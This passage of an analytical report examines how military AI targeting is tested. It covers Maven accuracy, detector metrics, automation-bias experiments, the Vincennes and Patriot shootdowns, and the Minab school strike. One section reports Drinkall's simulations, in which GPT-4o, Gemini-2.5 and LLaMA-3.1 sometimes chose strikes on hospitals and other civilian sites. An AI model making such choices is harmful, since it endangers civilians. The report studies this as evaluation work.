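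Such percentages mean little unless the task is known. In December 2017 the Maven team deployed its first algorithm to the Middle East, on video from ScanEagle drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Lower accuracy in 2024 does not show that Maven got worse, because telling a person from a building is easier than recognising particular military equipment, and the later tests may well have covered more kinds of terrain.

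### From a good box to a hit

Most detector scores measure how well the software's boxes match an annotator's, but a gunner cares whether the shot hits the target. In *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input*, Karlson, Ban and colleagues (2024), from the University of Pittsburgh and an Army analysis centre, tested how closely box accuracy is related to hitting the target. They simulated a gun turret that aimed at the middle of whatever box a detector produced.

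The researchers used 955 detections that the detector made on the same 760 drone images it had learned from. With each target assumed to be 1,000 metres away, the centre of the detector's box was off by about 0.2 metres on average and about 14 metres at worst. The detector's errors varied 12 to 18 times more than the errors from the turret's movement. The detector was therefore the main source of the simulated gun's aiming error, and a better motor would hardly have reduced it.

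To see which scores predicted hits, Karlson's team sorted most of the detections into five groups by how well their boxes overlapped the annotators' boxes, then simulated shots at six distances from 500 to 3,000 metres.

| Group | Average overlap (IoU) | Average confidence | Average precision, 0.5 rule | Average precision, 0.75 rule | Average precision over rules from 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
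| A | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| E | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The chance of a hit rose with each of these scores. But average precision under the common 0.5 rule was almost the same for groups B to E, even though their chances of a hit differed. A buyer who saw only that score would think the four detectors were equally good. Confidence, overlap, average recall and average precision taken over many rules all separated the groups better. Beyond 2,000 metres the scores were of little use, since the chance of a hit was below 10 per cent however well the detector performed.

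I would not rely much on confidence to judge any single shot. Its correlation with the aiming error was only −0.29 across individual detections, so it was a much better guide to the quality of a group of detections than to the quality of a single box. The overlap result is also partly a product of the method, because the researchers used overlap to form the groups.

A low overlap score can also understate how useful a detection is for aiming. In one image, the drone was so close to the camera that 11 boxes with an overlap below 0.5 still lay entirely within the drone. The usual rule counts all 11 as failed detections, but the simulated gun was certain to hit the drone when aimed using any of them.

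The targets in all these simulations stood still, so the researchers did not model the errors a moving target would add through the delay between image and shot. They also scored the detector on its own training images, so the results don't show how well it would handle snow, new angles or camouflage. The study did not test whether targets were correctly identified as threats either. The simulation counted a hit when the shot landed inside the annotator's box, so a boxed vegetable lorry would have counted the same as a rocket carrier.

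### Tools with no answer key

Testers can check a detector's output against what was in the picture, but language models now do military work for which there is often no known answer to check against. CSIS describes tools within Maven Smart System that let staff ask questions in ordinary language and work with their own documents. A former NGA official told Manson that such models can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help people interpret an enemy's intentions. Military Times reports that Maven uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft legal justifications for strikes.

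Some of these jobs have answers that testers can check, for example by comparing a summary with its source document. But two competent officers may rank the same ten targets differently, and testers may never learn what the enemy intended. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, evaluators dealt with this by judging whether each plan was valid. Testers can also look for choices that nearly everyone would call wrong.

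Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, took that approach at the Oxford Internet Institute. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, off-the-shelf models from three companies that have dealings with the Pentagon. In each simulation, six unnamed nations faced an air crisis over 14 turns, and one language model made the decisions for all six. Each nation could take three actions a turn from a list of 30, from diplomatic messages to air strikes. A separate model summarised events between turns. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and changed only the region.

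The scores depended on ten of the 30 actions. Five were strikes on civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The other five were strikes on "dual-use" sites that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a bridge or a railway station. These strikes may be lawful, depending on the circumstances. Drinkall estimated the civilian deaths from each strike by averaging the deaths in three similar attacks from a database of past conflicts. The estimate was 5 deaths for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

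He calculated four measures. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian sites per simulation, and the dual-use rate is the same for dual-use sites. With $C_r$ as the number of civilian strikes in simulation $r$ and $R$ as the number of simulations:

$$CTR = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} C_r$$

Mean SNCV, for "simulated non-combatant casualty value", is the average expected deaths over the set $S$ of all civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose:

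$$\text{Mean SNCV} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} SNCV_i$$

Max SNCV takes the worst strike in each simulation and averages those.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Mean SNCV, turns 1–4 | Mean SNCV, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | about two thirds | 17.4 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
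| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | about a third | 16.8 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | about a sixth | 14.8 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

All three models sometimes selected civilian sites to strike, and their choices became deadlier as the crisis went on. Gemini-2.5 made about a quarter as many civilian strikes as LLaMA-3.1, a gap too large to attribute to chance, while GPT-4o's count was not clearly different from either. Civilian strikes varied little by region.

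Drinkall concludes that when a military chooses a model, it also chooses a level of legal and moral risk. This matters for Maven because, according to CSIS, it has so far relied on Claude, which President Trump has ordered federal agencies to stop using. If models behave this differently in the same scenario, tests of Claude are a poor guide to how its replacement will behave.

The rates look less dramatic when compared with the number of actions in a simulation. Six nations with three actions in each of 14 turns can take up to 252 actions. Picking from the list at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes per simulation, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose them far less often than chance. Still, a human planning officer would be dismissed for proposing to bomb a hospital even once in 252 suggestions.

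The mean casualty score can also fall when expected civilian deaths rise. A model that strikes one hospital and nothing else scores 210, while one that strikes the same hospital and 20 bridges scores about 15, although it is expected to kill 100 more civilians. Total expected deaths per simulation would be a better measure to report alongside the civilian target rate.

Half of the 30 actions were military strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have pushed the models towards violence. He also cautions that the casualty values are rough and useful only for comparing models. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no military training, so newer or specially adapted ones could behave better or worse. No officer was there to reject a bad choice. No human players took on the same crisis either, so the results can't show whether people would have done better.

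The bigger limit on what the test shows about correct identification is that the action list stated what every target was, so a model that chose the hospital chose a target labeled as a hospital. In a real headquarters, the more likely danger is that a record mislabels a hospital as a command post. A model that always refuses to strike targets labeled as hospitals could still recommend bombing that one.

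### Retraining and human error

Supporters of these systems make the good point that engineers can retrain a model when conditions change. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that Drew Cukor, Maven's first leader, pushed the military to use barely tested systems in live wars because he believed that was the only way to improve them and to teach troops when to trust them. Pierson considers computer vision mature and blames institutions for its slow adoption. In her view, the approval process freezes a model at sign-off, so the model is bound to become outdated. She wants approvals to cover retraining and monitoring from the start.

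This is right about frozen models, but permission to retrain is not enough. The National Academies describe a cycle in which engineers notice that a deployed model has begun to make errors, recover the images it failed on, have trained people label them, retrain the model, and test the new version under both the old conditions and the new ones. Some makers of driverless cars save data from moments when the driver and the software disagree. In 2023 the Air Force was not ready to run such a cycle. Its aircraft would have had to record suitable data and send it back, and units near the front often lack the bandwidth. The usual tests before fielding, however realistic, happen too early to replace any of these steps.

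Retesting a retrained model on the old conditions is important but easy to skip. A model retrained on snow may have become worse in the desert, so its old desert score no longer applies. Cukor's approach also carries a risk, because if an immature model nominates targets, its mistakes may harm people while it is still being improved.

The other reply is that human analysts fail in unfamiliar conditions too. Pierson thinks AI systems often have to meet a higher standard than people do. Even in the 2024 Maven figures, the analysts got about one object in six wrong, and the published accounts give no human score for the bad weather in which Maven fell below 30 per cent. The comparison depends heavily on that missing score. If Maven scored 30 per cent and the analysts 40, the gap between them shrank from 24 points to 10, and the weather was too bad for both. If the analysts stayed at 75, the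 gap grew to 45 points, and relying on the software in a snowstorm would be reckless.

A fair test would give analysts and software the same images, from a place, season or angle new to both. The organisers would have independently established what the objects in the images were, and would record misses, false alarms and stated confidence for both the analysts and the software. Then they would give engineers and analysts the same number of days, the engineers to retrain the model and the analysts to study the new material, and test both again on images neither had seen.

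The second round would also show how long retraining takes. Whether that is fast enough depends on how quickly the enemy adapts. If it takes eight weeks to collect images, label them, retrain and test, and the enemy changes its camouflage every six, each updated model will be ready only after the camouflage has changed again.

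## Whether human review catches wrong identifications

An outdated detector might still be safe to use if people caught its mistakes before anyone fired. Armed forces often say that people do. Israel's military says that officers examine each target individually, and the United States has national policies to keep the use of force under human oversight. Such rules ensure that somebody approves each strike, but not that this person catches wrong identifications. Testers can measure how many are caught.

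### What reviewers add to the launcher example

In the earlier example, the detector flagged 585 of 10,000 vehicles, and only 90 of those were launchers. If reviewers look at every flag and keep 95 per cent of the real launchers, the share of the remaining flags that are correct depends on how many of the 495 false flags they reject.

| False flags rejected | Launchers approved | Other vehicles approved | Precision |
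|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 40% | 86 | 297 | 22% |
| 80% | 86 | 99 | 46% |
| 98% | 86 | 10 | 90% |

Reviewers who reject 80 per cent of the false flags triple the precision, yet more than half the vehicles they approve are still harmless. If haste cuts the rejection rate to 40 per cent, nearly four in five are harmless. In terms of odds, with $k$ for the share of true flags they keep and $s$ for the share of false flags they reject:

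$$\text{odds after review} = \frac{90}{495} \times \frac{k}{1-s}$$

Careful review multiplies the odds by 4.75, and hasty review by about 1.6.

Evaluators have to measure the reviewers' rejection rate on vehicles that the software flagged by mistake. A reviewer who can tell 99 per cent of ordinary lorries from launchers may do much worse on these, because they looked enough like launchers for the software to flag them.

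The time available to review each flag also depends on the number of reviewers. One person checking all 585 flags in an eight-hour shift has 49 seconds for each, while six people sharing the work have nearly five minutes. One officer reported a review time of 20 seconds for Lavender, less than half of the 49 seconds, though some researchers think early reports of such quick reviews were probably wrong.

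A headquarters might add a second reviewer. If the second also rejects 80 per cent of the false flags that the first let through, about 101 vehicles remain, 20 of them harmless, and precision rises to 80 per cent. But if the 99 harmless vehicles that got past the first reviewer are lorries carrying long pipes, which look like launch tubes from above, anyone who looks at the same image will probably make the same mistake. The second reviewer would then approve them all, and precision would stay at 46 per cent.

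Catching those lorries requires different evidence, such as a side view or a record of where each lorry loaded. The first reviewer needs such evidence too. A person who sees only the detector's image can correct mistakes caused by poor pattern recognition, but not mistakes caused by the image itself. Seeing the software's answer first makes the reviewer even less independent.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, a 2026 preprint, reports that people were right about 87 per cent of the time when an AI gave them instant and correct guidance, but only 50 per cent of the time when the instant guidance was false and the workload high. When the researchers combined people's answers into simulated groups of eight, the groups were right 99 per cent of the time with correct guidance and 74 per cent with false guidance. The researchers attribute the poor group result to correlated errors, since a machine's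 false answer can mislead many people at once. That is probably part of the reason, but people who are right only half the time add little to a vote even when their errors are independent.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when the evidence favours following it. Reviewers can make both mistakes, and a remedy for one may make the other worse.

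Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed team member then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the first answer or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

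Participants switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. Among those with AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group is uncertain because only 25 participants correctly answered both questions about how AI works. People also switched more readily for a half-trained AI than for a half-trained analyst.

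Switching was sometimes the right choice, because the first answer could be wrong and the advice right. The participants also found the task very hard, getting only 53 per cent of the practice aircraft right, barely better than tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. With AI advice, those who got every practice aircraft right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

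In May 2025 the same experiment was run at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, compared 236 cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. For trials with wrong advice alone, the researchers' model predicted that cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent.

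The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. The cadet figure probably overstates aversion, which appears much more common than bias. It covers 516 trials, about as many as 236 cadets would have had with AI advice in all five easier rounds, so it seems to count cadets as rejecting advice when they kept a first answer that the AI had confirmed.

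A rough correction assumes that half the advice was correct and that the cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice. On those assumptions, the AI correctly contradicted a cadet about 59 times. The cadets kept their wrong answer in about 30 of those cases, so they rejected about half of the advice that could have corrected them. They were good at resisting bad advice, giving up a right answer for a wrong one about 10 per cent of the time on the same assumptions.

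West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but the study can't establish that. The cadets were volunteers, they were much better at the task to begin with, and they took the test three years after the public did. They were also students who had never run a targeting cell. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants and more senior officers, who may behave differently.

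Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when they were told it was still in training. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the testing was good, but the same habit could lead well-trained officers to trust a detector too much if it did well on desert images and the force has since moved to snow.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 and 423 civilian participants. Each participant briefly saw eight images, each with a symbol marking it as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again,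 then chose whether to fire a missile.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told people that it could be wrong. Whether it looked human made little difference. In the second experiment, people still reversed their first answer 65 per cent of the time when a machine gave a different answer in a text box. People who felt unsure of their first answer were more likely to change it.

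The cadets probably resisted bad advice better partly because they could check it against the wings and tail on the screen, using a guide to what those features meant. Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol shown for about two thirds of a second, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. The researchers stress that their task did not model real military procedures. Still, reviewers who receive a name and a score without the underlying intelligence may be closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets.

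### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas in Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* describes the plane as an Airbus A300 with 290 people aboard. The cruiser shot it down about seven minutes after takeoff, killing everyone on board.

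The crew's reports differed from the ship's recorded data. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily and kept a nearly constant heading. It continuously transmitted Mode III, an identification signal that civilian aircraft use. But people in the ship's combat information centre reported Mode II, a military signal, on a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Some also believed the aircraft was descending towards them.

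Kahn and her co-authors treat the case as algorithm aversion, in which a crew under extreme stress rejected the ship's Aegis combat system's correct identification of an airliner. The Mode III signal alone did not prove that the aircraft was civilian, because military aircraft can also transmit it. But together with the steady climb, the signal was good evidence against an attack.

The crew of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes launched its missiles, but this did not stop the launch. A second opinion can prevent a mistake only if it reaches the person about to fire in time and that person acts on it.

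Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). While it was under way, Vice President George Bush insisted that the United States was not at fault, and defence officials said the airliner had been flying unusually fast for its altitude. The defence secretary approved the findings in August 1988 and directed Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

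### The Patriot battery and the British Tornado

In the 2003 case, the machine's classification was wrong. Late on 22 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery had misidentified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams, were killed.

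An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar, so the battery's crew would have believed they were the target. Waiting for more evidence can seem reckless to people in that position. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules of engagement.

The usual safeguards were also missing, so the battery's crew had no dependable second source to check the Patriot's wrong classification against. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was operating on its own because its communications suite was unavailable. Investigators suspected a power failure in the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment, though it had appeared to the aircrew to be working normally. A reply from that equipment could have contradicted the Patriot's classification, but a friendly aircraft that doesn't reply looks much like an enemy.

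The Ministry of Defence's report also identified the Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors, so it would be unfair to blame the failure entirely on the crew trusting the machine too much. Horowitz and Kahn describe this as one of two Patriot accidents in 2003 that together killed three people. They blame machine errors and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

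Trusting the ship's data more might have saved the 290 people on the airliner, but the two airmen might have lived if the Patriot's crew had trusted its classification less. Telling all crews to rely more on machines, or less, would have helped in one case and made the mistake more likely in the other. A force has to find out when its people should accept or reject the machine's output, and then measure whether they do so.

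### Measuring people and software together

Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, advise commanders to assess the person and the machine as a single system. A test of that system needs cases with known answers, and it should record what the software recommended, what the person decided and how long the decision took. For the launcher example, with assumed review times, the results might look like this:

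| Measure | Careful review | Hasty review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 5 minutes | 49 seconds |
| Override rate (all flags rejected) | 68% | 35% |
| False flags rejected | 80% | 40% |
| Launchers wrongly rejected | 5% | 5% |
| Precision after review | 46% | 22% |

The override rate is the easiest of these to collect, because the software can log every rejection and nobody has to establish what the vehicle was. It is also the easiest to misread, because it doesn't measure whether the rejections were correct. Someone who rejected 68 per cent of the flags at random would match the careful reviewers' override rate and leave precision at 15 per cent. The Vincennes crew would have counted as willing to overrule their display, even though they misidentified the aircraft.

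The organisers of an exercise can measure how many errors reviewers catch by inserting recommendations they know are wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers reject 40 of 50, the catch rate is 80 per cent, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 67 to 89 per cent. The planted errors should resemble the software's real mistakes. A tank on a motorway in central London is easy to reject, so rejecting it is little evidence that reviewers would catch the mistakes about lorries with pipes.

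Planted errors should also be rare, because people check more carefully when they expect mistakes. Kahn and her colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. More accurate software can therefore reduce the errors that get past reviewers by less than expected. Suppose an old system makes ten errors in 100 recommendations and reviewers catch eight, so two get through. A new system makes only two errors, but reviewers trust it more and catch only 20 per cent of its errors, so on average 1.6 get through. The new system makes 80 per cent fewer errors, but only 20 per cent fewer get past the reviewers.

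Logs from real work can show who catches whose mistakes. In a civilian example, *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which AI agents helped a human run laboratory work. The human detected 12 per cent of one group of agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third. Agents often found problems through code and logs, while the human could check whether results made physical sense. That division of labour is useful, but logs can include only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so they cannot replace tests with deliberately planted errors.

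Testers also have to measure accuracy and speed in the same test. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a study of how pay affects people's use of AI advice, participants had a time limit to sort distorted images into 16 classes. They could accept the AI's label or do the work themselves. The researchers recorded the number of images completed, the accuracy of the person and AI together, and how often people relied on the AI. With only the first measure, someone who accepted every label instantly would appear to perform best. Military testers should take the same measurements at several workloads, such as 10, 30 and 80 targets an hour, to find the pace at which reviewers start to catch a smaller share of wrong identifications.

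The aircraft experiments did not test whether reviewers find targets that the software never flags. A medical study, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), observed one reviewer who, in the last part of the study, checked only the events that the AI had suggested. The reviewer accepted nearly all of them and left the intervals between them unscored. This worked fairly well because the AI was strong in that part, but the reviewer would not have found any events it missed. In the launcher example, a reviewer who works this way would not find the ten launchers that the detector missed.

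### What makes review work

Supporters of human review can fairly reply that its worst results come from bad conditions. Holbrook's participants had almost no evidence, and the Patriot crew had little time and no reliable second source of information. The West Point cadets, who had training and could check the picture, followed wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public did.

The medical study also gives some support to having people do the job themselves first and then use AI as a quality check. The average error in this check fell from 35 to 21 with an AI whose reasoning people could inspect. Another measure of accuracy improved too, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Holbrook's team suggests requiring people to deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. The team's own participants had already committed to an answer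 and still reversed it most of the time, so a first answer offers limited protection, though it does give the force a record of which right answers people abandoned.

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, calls for exercises in which the AI makes plausible but flawed recommendations, and for displays that show the age of the sensor data and the uncertainty in a confidence score. In Ruzic's invented example, software flags a convoy as hostile with 92 per cent confidence and operators approve an attack. A separate intelligence cell then recognises the vehicles as allied and stops the strike. The example illustrates why checking a identification against separate evidence is more useful than having another person look at the same screen.

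Probasco and Toner's team wants operators involved in lethal missions to pass official examinations and their units to be certified regularly. This would help fill gaps in training, but a qualified operator with 20 seconds and one image is still a weak check. Certification should therefore include measuring the share of wrong identifications that operators catch when working at the pace the unit expects in war.

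A Washington hearing on 16 September 2026 examined conditions of this kind, after the Minab school strike had raised questions about how far staff relied on Maven. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had announced an examination of what military AI means for human rights and humanitarian protection. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to ensure control. They warned that approval means little when the person giving it lacks the time, information or power to challenge the recommendation. There was also a call for specialised training.

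The experiments support the warnings about time and information. Reviewers' power to reject a recommendation is harder to test in a laboratory, where doing so has no consequences for them. In a headquarters, an officer who keeps rejecting targets may have to explain the delay to a commander who wants more targets. An exercise could test the effect of this pressure by having a senior officer demand a quota in some runs but not others, and comparing the share of wrong identifications that reviewers catch.

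In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and civilian protection. A good test of the official assurance would be to ask what share of planted errors Maven's users catch, how fast they are working, and what evidence they have besides the software's own.

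## The Minab school strike: a precise attack on a wrongly recorded target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. American records still listed the site as a naval facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and any checks made before the strike failed to catch the error.

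Most of what outsiders know about the mistake comes from unnamed officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times published two of the resulting articles, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* in June and *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* in September. They agree on most points but come from the same news organisation and may share sources.

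### How many people died

Reported death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200. Minab's prosecutor gave 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Shalev also reports an independent count of 157, including 123 children, 15 of them six years old. Iranian state media gave 168, a figure that also appears in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026). The International Commission of Jurists (2026) put the toll at 175 or more in March. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 deaths in June, but in September it reported more than 150, including at least 123 children.

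The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that UN investigators counted at least 178 civilians killed in two American strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex in the town of Lamerd. The remaining 156 deaths, in Minab, match the prosecutor's figure, so the UN total probably relies on his count. The figures of 156 and 157 are the most detailed, but Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* noted in September that there had been no final accounting.

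### Who fired, and what the UN concluded

The United States has not accepted responsibility, though strong evidence indicates that it fired the missiles. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an initial military inquiry had found by early March that American forces were likely responsible. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the Pentagon's investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have been responsible because "other nations have Tomahawks", and said in June, "I don't think it was us." Shalev points out that although other nations own Tomahawks, only the United States fires them in this war.

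In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building, which would rule out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the mission interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, photographs and video for its report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters.

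The mission found that the attack was indiscriminate, not that the people who carried it out knew they were aiming at a school. It held that American forces were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, and that their failure to update the records and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) summarises this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building, which could mislead readers about what the mission concluded.

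The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described small mistakes that added up, which could amount to negligence without recklessness. However, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that senior commanders ignored warnings about outdated intelligence on Iranian targets for the sake of "expediency". This would support the mission's conclusion, though a general warning that many records were old would be weaker evidence than one that named Minab.

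The mission is not a court, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility, and the White House said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians. The official's statement does not address the mission's main charge, that American forces failed to check what the building was.

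### The unreleased Pentagon report

An Air Force general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted the findings in April. The Pentagon still described the inquiry as ongoing in October, although officials had told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Hegseth told staff that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

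The elections have passed, and no public sign of a release had appeared by early December. On 22 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarising Iranian state media, reported in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) that Tehran had started legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* covers a separate military report, about an Iranian attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait.

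Congress may force the Pentagon to release its findings. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has a similar aim. But the Pentagon could easily avoid that deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished.

### How the school stayed in the database

The school was built on land that had been part of the Guard's compound, and the UN mission says it had operated since 2016. Satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated it from the base, apparently by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings, as Albergotti notes.

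Cooper told Congress that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. The base may well have been a lawful target, but that would not make it lawful to target a school beside it.

In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database that staff use to develop targets, and the remarks never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

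That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people often have to enter changes by hand. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote of its "long-standing deficiencies" and called it "unable to meet current needs". The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with a more automated system called MARS, but the replacement is years behind schedule. Both systems are now in use, and MIDB is still the authoritative source under a doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026, after the strike.

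MIDB also serves as the national database for no-strike lists. The outdated entry allowed the school to be listed as a target, and presumably the same mistake kept it off the no-strike list, where it belonged. Staff who checked the target list against the no-strike list would have found no conflict, because both relied on the same wrong information.

Entries for other countries have also been badly out of date. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for places such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old. From 2017, staff updated several thousand North Korean targets, and updating the critical information alone took more than a year. At a similar pace, rechecking 1,000 Iranian targets would take months, so staff would have had to start before the last days of February.

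Old imagery explains only part of the mistake. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery seven years out of date, so it dated from about 2019, when the wall and the play markings were already there. Unless the picture was poor, someone who examined it closely could have seen them, much as the analyst did. A newer picture would have helped only if somebody had looked at it and corrected the database.

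### The last checks before the strike

As the attack approached, planners looked for targets that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Maven processed the Minab entry with the others and recommended it as a target for the first day. In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing such lists and assessing how each target served the operation's objectives. Maven did much of this work in several minutes, officials told the Los Angeles Times.

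The database listed the school as a naval facility, a type of target that fit the objectives, so the lost hours would have helped only if someone had used them to check another source.

Civilian-harm specialists might have identified the school, since their work includes mapping schools and other civilian places around a target. None of them reviewed the site, partly because of staff cuts and a decision not to involve them in planning. Their review was routine by then but not mandatory. It is unclear whether it would have raised enough doubt to stop the strike.

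Target vetting was another opportunity to catch the error, because it covers new imagery and any disagreement over what a target is. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted targets before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the investigation has raised questions about whether commanders followed the procedures. Outsiders don't know whether anyone vetted the Minab entry. If someone did, they failed to identify the school, even though it had its own website.

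Reviewers would also normally check planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, Albergotti's military sources said. If they see an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images for changes. The software can find changes that people overlook, so using it only after a person has noticed something odd wastes much of its value.

### The dispute over AI's part

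Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that the humans who gathered intelligence and built the target lists were to blame. He argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than people, and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

Albergotti's sources are right about where the error began, since the entry was wrong years before Maven became central to American targeting. His claim about AI is plausible, but it applies to software set up to search public sources for every target. Maven combined more than 150 data inputs, and the school still came out as a recommended target.

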